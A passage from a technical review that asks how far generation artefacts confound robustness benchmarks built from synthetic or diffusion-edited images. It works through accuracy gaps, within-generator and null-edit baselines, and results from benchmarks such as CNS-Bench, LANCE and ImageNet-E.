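| SDXL autoencoder | 16.5% | 62.9% | 91.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder | 56.6% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1 autoencoder | 70.3% | 94.6% | 98.0% |

The resizing control matters because Wu and colleagues selected words that the network had read correctly, so any change could only lower its score. Resizing alone lowered it only slightly, and the autoencoder caused the rest of the loss. Encoding and decoding an image could leave a shop sign almost as readable as before while badly damaging the print on a bottle. Faces showed a similar pattern. At 256 pixels, a face-recognition network gave small faces a similarity of 0.85 to the originals after resizing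 alone, but only 0.18 after the SDXL autoencoder and 0.52 after FLUX.1's.

Some of the words the network no longer recognised may have become unreadable to people too. In those cases, the network fails because visible detail is missing, not because of an invisible pattern. The failure is still not a semantic weakness, because the same network recognised the same words in the original images.

Newer autoencoders preserve more detail. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports an autoencoder that is 16.9 percentage points more accurate than FLUX.1's on small text and raises the similarity of small faces to the originals from 0.53 to 0.65. Measurements on SDXL may therefore exaggerate the problem in a test set made with a current system.

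*Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to ordinary classification, sorting microscope images into nine types of tissue. Accuracy was 96.3% on the original images, 94.4% after the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, 96.0% after the Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder, which stores four times as many numbers, and 89.2% after DC-AE, which compresses images much more strongly. Retraining the decoders on tissue images reduced the drop in accuracy with DC-AE from about 7 points to less than 2. The paper doesn't state whether the tissue classifiers were trained on original or reconstructed images, so these figures may again understate the effect on a classifier trained only on originals.

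Yellapragada and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in a second measurement, which compared the features that UNI, an existing pathology network, computed before and after the round trip. On a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction, the similarity was 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 3, 0.84 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.73 for DC-AE. Ordinary JPEG compression at quality 75 gave 0.99. The round trip clearly changed the features this fixed network computed, but such a change does not necessarily alter a classifier's label.

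Comparable figures for standard ImageNet classifiers are harder to find. The closest evidence comes from Prabhu and colleagues, whose editing pipeline barely reduced accuracy when it left the content unchanged. This fits the results for large text better than those for small text, since ImageNet's labels usually describe a prominent object.

### Vision-language models on matched images

In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared how vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, respond to photographs and to generated pictures of roughly the same scene. They had GPT-4V describe each photograph, corrected the description with the help of human annotations, and generated several pictures from it with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They discarded pictures in which a segmentation program found extra or missing objects, then kept those closest to the photograph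 and its description.

POPE is a set of questions about whether a picture contains a given object. When the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, LLaVA-v1.5 was right 90.0% of the time on photographs and 84.4% on generated pictures. Qwen-VL fell from 86.1% to 78.4%. The weaker model mPLUG-Owl barely changed, from 60.2% to 58.9%, but it answered "yes" to most questions anyway. When asked to describe the pictures, the models also generally mentioned more absent objects for generated pictures than for photographs.

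Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to non-semantic cues in the generated images. The models they tested also answered "yes" less often. LLaVA-v1.5's share of "yes" answers fell from 51% to 45%, which Gao and colleagues interpret as lower confidence. This shift explains an apparent exception. Qwen-VL improved from 82.5% to 87.4% on a different set of questions, but these were all about absent objects, so the right answer was always "no".

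A simpler explanation is that some objects had become smaller, malformed or absent despite the filtering, which would have given the models good reason to say "no". Questions about number, action and state also produced many of the additional errors. If a photograph shows four cups and its generated counterpart shows three, a model that correctly counts three is marked wrong because it is scored against the original answer. The study shows that models trained mainly on photographs can do worse on generated pictures, but it doesn't establish that invisible traces are the cause.

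Gao and colleagues looked for a cause in the component that converts image features into input for the language model. The gap between photographs and generated pictures was 6.4 points on a combined score in a version of LLaVA with a single-layer component, and 4.4 points in a version with a deeper one. If the pictures alone caused the gap, it should vary less between models. But the two versions also used different language models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the component. All the models tested were fairly small and early, with at most 13 billion parameters, so the gap may be a different size in current systems.

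### When generated images score higher

Traces can also work in a generated image's favour. Xu, Deng and colleagues (*Invisible Relevance Bias*, 2023) studied models that search a collection for the image that best fits a caption. They used SDXL to generate a counterpart to each photograph and put both in the same collection. Human raters judged the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of pairs from one dataset, the generated image more relevant in 14%, and the two equally relevant in the rest.

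The model FLAVA ranked the matching generated picture first in 61% of searches and the matching photograph first in 9%. For BEIT-3, both figures were about 40%, so not every model strongly favours generated pictures, even when the images are the same.

To investigate the cause, Xu and colleagues trained a version of another search model, VSE, to stop favouring generated pictures. Compared with the original model, this version shifted the features of generated pictures in a similar way whatever they showed. Adding the opposite shift to the features of photographs made the original model favour the photographs. This is good evidence that a common change in the features can alter a ranking, but weaker evidence that the generator's invisible traces cause that change, because generated pictures may also share visible traits, such as a tidy composition.

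A search model is especially sensitive to this small bonus because it compares photographs directly with generated pictures. When a collection contained only generated pictures, FLAVA found the right one about as well as it did among photographs. A classifier compares labels for a single picture, so a trace that raises every label's score equally doesn't change its answer. FLAVA's strong preference therefore doesn't imply an equally strong effect on object recognition.

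In some classification tests, generated images are no harder than photographs. Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, trained a ResNet-50 on real images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. It scored 96.3% on real images, 93.5% on images from the diffusion-based generator LSGM and 98.7% on images from the GAN StyleGAN-XL. However, they had kept only generated images that another classifier labelled with more than 80% confidence, which removed many difficult ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* also found that ImageNet classifiers trained on photographs handle generated images well.

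These scores show that traces need not prevent recognition, but easy subjects could be masking their effect.

### Which tests are most exposed

Small objects are at particular risk because an autoencoder has few latent values to represent them. Image resolution matters for the same reason. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the text-reading network recognised 71% of large words after SDXL's autoencoder had encoded and decoded the images at 256 pixels, 91% at 512 and 96% at 1,024.

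Resizing an image for the classifier can mask some generation artefacts. Shrinking a 512-pixel image to 224 pixels removes all frequencies above about 44% of the original maximum, so it no longer matters whether the autoencoder lost detail in that range. The coarser traces that Cozzolino and colleagues found in regenerated images would survive the shrinking. An image generated at 256 pixels and cropped to 224 keeps nearly all of its fine-scale artefacts.

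Tasks that depend on texture are also more vulnerable to these traces. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than models for everyday photographs, while medical models rely more on colour. The tissue results show that an autoencoder that compresses strongly can seriously harm the accuracy of medical classifiers, though milder ones have little effect. Classes that look alike are also vulnerable, since they often differ only in fine detail.

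The risk can therefore differ between two labels for the same picture. A sled and its dog team fill much of the frame, and their outlines survive a round trip well, so lost texture is less of a concern when the label being tested is "dog sled" than when it is the dogs' breed. To identify a schnauzer, for example, the classifier may rely partly on its wiry coat.

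## What does the accuracy gap between real and generated images measure?

The most direct way to look for an artefact effect is to run a classifier on photographs and on generated images of the same classes, then compare the two accuracies. The difference is the real-synthetic gap:

G = A_gen − A_real

The accuracy gap is G = A_gen − A_real, where A_gen is the accuracy on generated images and A_real is the accuracy on photographs. If G is negative, the classifier makes more mistakes on generated images. The gap can't be attributed to artefacts alone, because the two sets of images usually differ in many other ways, some of which make the generated images easier.

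### Gaps in both directions

Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, tested the ImageNet classifier ResNet-RS-152 on 50,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 for each class. The prompts were ImageNet's own class descriptions. The classifier got 68.5% of these pictures right, 12.3 points lower than its 80.8% on ImageNet's validation photographs.

For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on generated images and measured accuracies both below and above its usual score on ImageNet photographs, about 80%. ResNet-50 classified 68% of Stable Diffusion's images correctly when the prompt was "a picture of a" followed by the class name, and 74% after they fitted the prompts to ImageNet with textual inversion. It classified 91% of the plain images in the finished benchmark correctly. These images show no snow or other nuisance shift.

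These three figures are not successive steps of one experiment. The networks may have had different weights, and the 100 classes behind the first two figures may not be the same 100 as in the benchmark. The usual ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes. When Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures for all 1,000 classes, ResNet-50's accuracy on plain pictures was lower, so the choice of classes accounts for part of the 91%.

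Filtering probably accounts for another part of the gap. Dünkel and colleagues generated 70,000 series of six pictures, each running from plain to strongly shifted. They kept the 32,028 series in which all six pictures passed an automatic check that the class was still present. A plain picture was therefore kept only if its most heavily altered version also passed, which favours clear pictures.

The sign of the gap can also depend on the classifier. On a second set of Stable Diffusion pictures, made with weaker prompt guidance, Marwood and colleagues found that ResNet-RS-152 scored 59.2%, more than 21 points below its score on photographs. They then used CLIP as a classifier by picking the class description that best matched each picture. CLIP scored 74.9% on the same generated pictures and 70.1% on photographs. CLIP may have had an advantage because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses part of CLIP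 to process its prompts. If CLIP encodes a class name incorrectly, the generator may draw the wrong thing and CLIP may still match the picture to that class.

*The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports that VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier, had a correct label among its top three for about 83% of real images of cats and dogs but only 15% of generated ones. Severe artefacts could cause such a gap, and so could pictures that barely resemble cats or dogs. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

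### The parts of the gap

As a rough accounting, the gap is a sum of gains and losses:

G ≈ gain from easy content + gain from filtering − loss from misread class names and wrong labels − loss from artefacts

The parts can interact, so the sum is only approximate. Still, some experiments changed one part while leaving the generator and the classifier alone.

Marwood and colleagues measured how much of the gap came from ambiguous class names. ImageNet's "drake" is a duck, but Stable Diffusion drew the musician. ImageNet's whiskey jugs are all clay jars with distinctive labels, but the generator drew other kinds too. They reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified the descriptions of 105 where they judged ambiguity to be the only problem. Overall accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.2%. Since they replaced the images for only those 105 classes, accuracy in them must have risen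 by about 35 points on average. Ambiguous names in about a tenth of the classes had therefore caused nearly a third of the original gap.

Textual inversion approaches the same problem through photographs. To learn the new "word" for a class, the program adjusts the list of numbers v that represents it:

minimise over v: average of ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, "a photo of a [v]")‖²

This is the diffusion model's usual training penalty, but the program computes it only on photographs of that class and changes only v. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 such steps for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The resulting words can capture details that a class name leaves open, such as the breed of dog or type of bridge in ImageNet's photographs.

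Textual inversion doesn't change the autoencoder or the denoiser's weights, so it can't remove the traces these components leave in every picture. The rise from 68% to 74% in the test by Dünkel and colleagues therefore probably reflects better-matched content. A learned word might also reproduce the look of ImageNet's photographs, such as their lighting, so the gain may not come only from the objects.

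Easy content has the opposite effect. Generators tend to produce typical examples, and Marwood and colleagues tested the effect of making the pictures more varied. They first lowered the guidance weight from 7.5 to 2.5, then also gave each picture its own prompt with random modifiers such as "uncommon", "partially occluded" or "overexposed". They measured variety by how far the CLIP features for a class spread around their average. They also trained a new classifier on each set of pictures and tested it on photographs.

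| Set of images | Spread of features (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy of the photograph-trained classifier on the set | Accuracy on photographs after training on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified names, guidance 7.5 | 1.23 | 72.2% | 26.3% |
| Clarified names, guidance 2.5 | 2.05 | 59.2% | 43.4% |
| Random modifiers | 2.49 | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% | 80.8% |

The classifier trained on photographs became less accurate as the generated pictures became more varied. The weaker guidance that makes pictures more varied can also make them malformed or off-topic, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. But the more varied sets were much better for training, which would be surprising if they had mainly contained more bad pictures. The uniformity of the first set probably hid many of the generator's shortcomings.

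People can also find images easier to classify when the content is typical. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), four embryologists graded real and generated images of early embryos. They were more accurate on the generated images and agreed with one another more often. The paper attributes this to the generated embryos showing the features of their intended grade more clearly. This kind of advantage doesn't depend on traces that only a neural network can detect.

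Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on generated CIFAR-10 images. They divide the difference between real and synthetic data into an appearance gap (unrealistic textures), a content gap (missing or rare compositions) and a quality gap (distorted structures, such as a fish with two heads). They conclude that content matters most, partly because their photograph-trained classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong or unsure it is, was close to zero for many generated images. They reason that distorted images would have produced high losses, but their confidence filter may already have removed many of those images.

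An average gap can also hide large differences between classes. In an experiment in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), CLIP returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set was supposed to contain the right label 98% of the time. One version of the method used only generated images to decide how inclusive the sets had to be. On real photographs, the sets contained the right label 99.8% of the time for the barracouta and 94.8% for the American robin, but only 6.9% for the admiral. The likely cause is an ambiguous name, since ImageNet's admiral is a butterfly but the word usually means a naval officer.

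### Newer generators and what a raw gap can show

The accuracy gap can shrink while artefacts get worse. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were only class names, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs was more accurate on pictures from newer generators. But the paper also finds that fine texture got worse, based on classifiers trained on generated pictures and tested on real data. Classifiers that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so had to rely on texture, fell much further behind their photograph-trained counterparts than classifiers that saw only depth maps, which show shapes without texture.

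The newer pictures often had one clearly visible object in the centre and a plain or blurred background, which may have raised accuracy by more than the poorer texture lowered it. Someone who looked only at the gap would have concluded that artefacts were disappearing.

Suppose that artefacts lower a classifier's accuracy on generated images by 8 points and wrong labels lower it by 4, while easier content raises it by 12. The gap is then zero, even though artefacts cause many mistakes. A small or positive gap therefore doesn't rule out an artefact effect. If accuracy is 12 points lower on generated images than on real ones, the artefact effect may still be larger than 12 points, because easy content may offset part of it.

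### The within-generator baseline

A tester who wants to know how snow affects a classifier can avoid part of this problem by leaving photographs out of the comparison. The tester generates plain and snowy pictures with the same generator and measures how much lower the accuracy is on the snowy ones. The accuracy on the plain pictures is the within-generator baseline. If artefacts lower both accuracies by the same amount, they don't change the measured drop.

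The condition is easiest to see as a difference of differences, where the drop on generated pictures is compared with the drop on photographs:

[A_gen(plain) − A_gen(snow)] − [A_real(plain) − A_real(snow)] = G(plain) − G(snow)

The error in the measured effect of snow equals the difference between the real-synthetic accuracy gaps for plain and snowy images. Even a gap of −30 points causes no error if it is the same for both.

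The following figures are invented. In the second row, artefacts lower accuracy by 12 points on all pictures. In the third, they lower it by 12 points on plain pictures and 18 on snowy ones.

| Images | Plain | Snow | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Generated, equal artefact cost | 68% | 58% | 10 points |
| Generated, higher artefact cost in snow | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

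If artefacts reduce accuracy equally with and without snow, the baseline comparison gives the correct drop of 10 points, whereas comparing generated snow with plain photographs would give 22. If artefacts reduce accuracy more in snow, the baseline comparison gives 16 points, and the tester wrongly attributes 6 points of artefact damage to the snow.

There is good reason to expect artefacts to reduce accuracy more on some generated images than on others. Autoencoders reproduce fine detail such as falling snow poorly, and the frequency spectrum generally changes more in cluttered scenes than in simple ones. A generator may also have been trained on few pictures of, say, a toucan in a snowstorm, and may draw the bird badly. Even identical artefacts can reduce accuracy more on snowy pictures, where the correct label's score is often closer to the next highest.

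Wrong labels can also become more common as the shift gets stronger. Dünkel and colleagues labelled snowy and cartoon-style pictures made from good plain ones. About 98% still clearly showed their class at a moderate strength, but only 71% did at the highest. Without a filter, the baseline would have counted many of the pictures that didn't clearly show their class as failures caused by the shift.

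Filtering the generated images can cause the opposite error and make the measured drop in accuracy too small. Vendrow and colleagues kept 92.6% of their plain pictures but only 60.1% of those that placed an object in the water. They compared accuracy on the same classes in both sets, so a change in the mix of classes could not distort the result. Within a class, however, the water pictures that passed the filter may be unusually clear and therefore easier to classify.

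### Graded shifts in CNS-Bench

In the simplest version of this method, the tester writes two prompts, one with snow and one without. The second picture may then show the object from another angle or in another place, even if both start from the same noise. Dünkel and colleagues instead used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for the generator:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the generator's original weights, θ_LoRA for the adapter and s for the strength of the shift. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts, then raised s from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They kept the starting noise the same and switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms. The six pictures in a series therefore show much the same scene, so differences in pose and viewpoint largely cancel out within each series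 as well as on average.

This let Dünkel and colleagues find the failure point of each series, which is the smallest s at which the classifier gives a wrong label. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many occurred suddenly at around s = 1.5 with the cartoon style. They suggest that classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That answer is defensible for a cartoon of a fox and is unrelated to generation artefacts.

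On average, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on plain pictures to 89% at s = 1 and 72% at s = 2.5. In a small user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at s = 1 and 84% at s = 2.5. Accuracy fell further as the shift became easier to see. Either the content or artefacts that worsened with s would produce this pattern. The artefacts could well worsen, because a higher s moves the generator's weights further from their original values.

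To compare classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues used the relative corruption error:

rCE = Σ_s [E_f(s) − E_f(0)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)]

E_f(s) is the error rate of classifier f at strength s. Subtracting the error rate on plain pictures, E_f(0), applies the within-generator baseline. Dividing this difference by the same difference for AlexNet, an old and fragile network, puts easy and difficult shifts on a similar scale. A value of 0.6 means the classifier's error rate rose 60% as much as AlexNet's. The division would also cancel the effect of artefacts that grow with s, but only if they raised the two networks' error rates in the same ratio as the shift does.

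The choice of baseline can change which classifier looks more robust. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, made fewer errors overall than DeiT3, a vision transformer. Relative to AlexNet, ConvNeXt's total was 0.36 and DeiT3's was 0.40. Subtracting each network's errors on plain generated pictures put DeiT3 ahead, with 0.61 against ConvNeXt's 0.69. When Dünkel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy on real ImageNet photographs instead, ConvNeXt was ahead again.

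The paper lists "biases arising from the real vs. synthetic distribution shift" among the method's limitations, though the researchers say they tried to address these biases carefully.

### Do model rankings survive?

Many testers mainly want to know which of several classifiers is best. Artefacts do not interfere with that comparison if they lower every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. But if one classifier leads another by 2 points on photographs and loses 3 points more to artefacts, their order reverses on generated images.

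Dünkel and colleagues report accuracies that show how much the ranking of models can change between test sets. The comparison is only rough, because the photographs cover 1,000 classes and the generated pictures cover 100.

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Plain generated pictures | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 87% | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 91% | 72% |
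| ResNet-152 | 81.7% | 89% | 73% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.7% | 91% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 93% | 79% |

ResNet-152 scores 10 points higher than the much smaller ResNet-18 on photographs, but the two are almost level on plain generated pictures because those pictures are so easy. CLIP has the lowest score of the six models on plain pictures and the highest at the strongest shift. CLIP may be more robust, but the benchmark's filter relied partly on CLIP's features and could have kept more of the pictures that CLIP handles well.

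Recent work with closely matched content is more encouraging. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes synthetic recreations of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A neural network could easily tell the real images from the synthetic ones, but classifiers with higher error on synthetic images also tended to have higher error on photographs. These classifiers were trained only on synthetic images, so the result may not hold for classifiers trained on photographs. The paper also shows that some classifiers can do poorly on photographs without any sign of it in their scores on synthetic images.

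In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested rankings directly on drone images, using models that locate objects as well as name them. In their first case, four vision-language systems had to detect road debris in 76 photographs and in 200 images that Nano Banana Pro generated from real drone footage. People had checked the images and marked the debris by hand. All four systems scored lower on the generated images, but their ranking stayed the same. The top system also stayed first when Zhi and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images to allow for chance.

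Their second case had the opposite result. Four detectors trained on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, all scored higher on 446 images from a different generator than on 1,610 VisDrone photographs. A different detector came first on each set, and three of the six pairs of detectors swapped order. Zhi and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty here, so some of the swaps could be due to chance. The generated images also differed in content, showing scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and street vending, and they contained fewer small objects than real images of the same scenarios. Such differences could change a ranking even if the generator had left no artefacts.

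## What does a null edit or reconstruction show, and what does it miss?

A tester who edits photographs can compare each edited picture with its original, which avoids many of the content differences that contribute to an accuracy gap. The tester can also run the original through the editor without asking for any change, a control called a null edit. In the dog-sled example, the null edit inverts the photograph and regenerates it with a caption that still says "huskies". The reconstruction baseline is the classifier's accuracy on a set of null-edited photographs, compared with its accuracy on the originals.

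If accuracy stays the same after a null edit or reconstruction, we can attribute later failures to the requested content rather than to the editor only by assuming that the editor does no more damage when it changes a picture than when it reproduces one.

### The composition requirement

The null edit has a formal counterpart in research on counterfactual images, which show what a picture would look like if one fact about its subject were different. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, start from the axioms that every causal model obeys. One of these, composition, states that setting a variable to the value it already has must leave everything else unchanged. Let F(x, c, c′) be the picture that an editor makes from photograph x when the caption changes from c to c′. Composition then requires:

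F(x, c, c) = x

Monteiro and colleagues use attributes such as "smiling" where this formula has captions. Real editors meet the requirement only approximately, so they measure the distance d between the photograph and the result of m null edits in a row:

composition = d(x, F^m(x, c, c))

Repeating a null edit exposes losses that are small at first. In a test on coloured handwritten digits, the distance between the originals and the output of one autoencoder-based model was 6.0 after one null edit and 17.4 after ten. The distance was 19.0 for a version of the model that ignored the original and drew some digit of the right kind and colour, so little of the individual handwriting was left after ten null edits.

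The result also depends on the choice of distance. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) found that the average difference between pixels was not informative for natural images such as faces, so it also used LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes for the two images. For testing a classifier, the most relevant distance is the change in its output, which the reconstruction baseline measures directly.

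An editor that always returns the photograph unchanged satisfies composition perfectly, with a distance of zero, but is useless. Monteiro and colleagues included such a "model" in the digit experiment. When they requested a different digit, only 10.5% of its pictures showed the right one, about what guessing would give. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same objection, noting that the composition score does not involve the edits.

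In working editors, preserving the original image can conflict with making the requested change. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in photographs of celebrities with a model that can copy varying amounts of information from the original. When the model copied all 42 layers of information, the null-edit distance was only 3.7, but the edits had an F1 score of 0.85 on a smile detector, where 1 is perfect. When it copied only 8 layers, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the null-edit distance rose to 20.9. A good null-edit result may therefore reflect close copying, which the editor has to give up to make a substantial change.

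### How much of the pipeline each control covers

Testers can choose among several controls, which differ in how many of the editor's steps they include.

| Picture | What happens to the dog-sled photograph | What the control leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder round trip | Encoding and decoding | Inversion, denoising and any change |
| Null edit | Inversion, then regeneration with the original caption | Any change |
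| Sham edit | Inversion, then a change of similar size that keeps the breed, such as different huskies | Only the change under test |
| Tested edit | Inversion, then regeneration with "schnauzers" | Nothing |

With A for accuracy, the total drop splits into successive steps:

A(original) − A(edit) = [A(original) − A(null)] + [A(null) − A(sham)] + [A(sham) − A(edit)]

This equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. But the last step isolates the content under test only if the sham edit causes as much artefact damage as the tested edit and has no relevant effect on content.

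### Reconstructions and random edits in LANCE

LANCE, the system behind the dog-sled example, is unusual in having both a null edit and something close to a sham edit. Prabhu and colleagues took photographs from the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, for which classifiers are known to rely on context. One model captioned each photograph, and a language model changed one aspect of the caption (subject, object, background, adjective or style, such as "photo" to "painting"). Stable Diffusion 1.4 then made the edited picture.

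For the null edits, the researchers reconstructed the photographs without changing the caption. They also made random edits, in which a language model filled in a different word at a random place in the caption. The table shows how often each classifier's first answer was right.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
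| Null edits | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| Random edits | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| Targeted edits | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

Null edits cause almost no drop in performance. Prabhu and colleagues take this as verification that image generation did not cause the drop on targeted edits. The results are less uniform when the drop is split into steps.

| Step, in percentage points | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
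|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original to null edit | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.35 |
| Null edit to random edit | −1.05 | −3.51 | +0.55 | −5.77 |
| Random edit to targeted edit | −4.80 | −2.91 | −4.61 | −1.86 |
| Total | −5.85 | −6.42 | −4.24 | −7.98 |

About 77% of CLIP's drop already appears with random edits, compared with 18% of ResNet-50's. ConvNeXt does slightly better on random edits than on null edits, so its drop appears only with targeted edits.

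If random and targeted edits cause equal artefact damage, and random content changes don't make the pictures easier on average, then artefacts explain at most 1.05 of the 5.85 points that ResNet-50 loses, but could explain up to 6.12 of the 7.98 that CLIP loses. For ResNet-50, the random edits are better evidence that content matters than the null edit is, because they made the generator change something, like the targeted ones.

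Random edits are an imperfect sham, however, because they also change content. Replacing the word "snow" could remove a cue that the classifier needs, and subtracting the resulting drop would hide a real semantic weakness. Random edits may also produce more out-of-class images. For targeted edits, Prabhu and colleagues discarded caption changes that came too close to the class name. They list two constraints for random edits, neither of which protects that name. The replaced word could not be a filler such as "the", and the picture's CLIP similarity had to be higher for the new word than for the old one.

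The second constraint makes CLIP's own result hard to interpret. It selects pictures that CLIP no longer associates strongly with part of the original caption, and CLIP may also be less likely to give those pictures the original label. Some of CLIP's 5.77-point drop could therefore come from the selection. The targeted edits also went through CLIP-based filters.

The pattern also changes if an answer counts as correct whenever the right label is among the classifier's top five. ResNet-50 then scores 96.18% on null edits, 92.25% on random edits and 92.96% on targeted edits, so these scores don't show that targeted edits are harder for it than random ones. CLIP also does slightly worse on random edits than on targeted ones. A label that falls out of the top five suggests a more complete failure, which would fit images that no longer show the class.

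Chance could also account for some of the steps. The published percentages are consistent with 576 originals, 387 random edits and 781 targeted edits, although the paper describes a base set of 750 photographs. If every picture counts as an independent sample, the step from random to targeted edits has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 2.6 points for ResNet-50 and 3.1 for CLIP. ResNet-50's step of 4.80 points is a little under two standard errors, and CLIP's step of 1.86 is well under one.

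Part of a drop could also come from a different mix of photographs, because the edits are unevenly distributed. One photograph can have several targeted edits while another has none, and the system made more usable edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". Testers can avoid this problem by comparing each edit with its own original and giving every photograph equal weight.

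Null edits can also have little effect on average but a large effect on one class. In a follow-up to LANCE, *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, Li, Togo and colleagues (2024) report that ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 95% to 81% for "dog sled" and from 83% to 40% for "howler monkey". They report no null or random edits for these classes. The near-zero drop from null edits in LANCE is an average over 15 classes, so it cannot show how null edits would affect these two. A 10-point drop in one class would change the average by less than one point, and a gain in another could offset it.

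### Where the baseline is not zero

Null edits did reduce accuracy in another benchmark, *ImageNet-E*, for which Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the backgrounds, sizes and positions of animals in 4,352 photographs. To edit a background, they added random noise to the photograph and removed it in 50 steps with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. At every step they put the original animal back, with a matching amount of noise, so the model mainly redrew the background. A setting, λ, pushed the new background towards simpler texture when negative and more complex texture when positive. Setting λ to 0 gave a null edit.

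| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Drop after null edit | Drop with simpler background | Drop with more complex background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 |
| ViT-B | 95.38% | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 |
| CLIP | 80.01% | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 |

Li and colleagues call the drop caused by the null edit negligible compared with the effects of the edits. In absolute terms, this is fair for ConvNeXt-B on complex backgrounds, which drops only 0.69 points under the null edit. But CLIP's null-edit drop is 42% of its drop on simpler backgrounds and 32% of its drop on more complex ones.

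Subtracting the null-edit baseline can change which model looks more sensitive to the background. On complex backgrounds, CLIP drops 15.28 points and ResNet-50 drops 13.35. After subtracting each model's drop on null edits, ResNet-50 has the larger drop, at 11.38 points compared with 10.40 for CLIP. The subtraction assumes that the effects of the pipeline and the background are additive, which may not be true.

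This null edit is also a tougher test than the one in LANCE. It starts from fresh random noise, with no step to recover the original background, so the model redraws the details as it would during a real edit. It can also change some background content, so the 1.97-point drop may not all come from artefacts.

However, the null edit sets λ = 0, which switches off the part of the editor that makes the background simpler or more complex. That part lowers or raises the total strength of the waves in the image's frequency spectrum. A background with more pebbles and one with an unnaturally strong spectrum could both satisfy a request for more complexity, and the null edit doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each.

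A null edit is also a valid baseline only for the type of edit it imitates. To change an animal's size, Li and colleagues first removed the animal, filled the hole and then ran 25 denoising steps instead of 50. CLIP dropped 3.33 points when the animals were enlarged and 4.88 points after the null edit of the background. The two pipelines differ too much for this gap to show that enlargement helps CLIP, though it may, since large animals are easier to see.

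Reconstruction baselines have spread to other tasks. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that label every pixel of an image, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. On one set of photographs, the average score was 84.43 for the originals, 83.19 for reconstructions, 80.47 after a change to an object's colour and 60.04 after a change to its material.

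Yin and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the score on edited images by the score on reconstructions, which leaves the reconstruction loss out of the measured effect. They too describe the loss as negligible compared with the effect of the edits. It is only 5% of the total drop for material, but 31% for colour, where the edits have a smaller effect.

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit chest X-rays, for example by removing a pacemaker or the signs of a disease. When it inverted and reconstructed unedited X-rays, a classifier's raw scores changed by "close to zero". Raw scores are a more sensitive check than accuracy because they can change even when the predicted label doesn't. But the paper gives no numbers, and an average change near zero could hide increases and decreases that cancel out. The reconstructions also garbled the small text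 in the corners of the X-rays, which matters if the classifier has learned to use that text.

### Why an edit can do more damage than a null edit

Let s be the strength of an edit, with s = 0 for a null edit. The drop in accuracy then has two parts, if wrong labels are left aside:

drop(s) = artefact damage(s) + effect of the new content(s)

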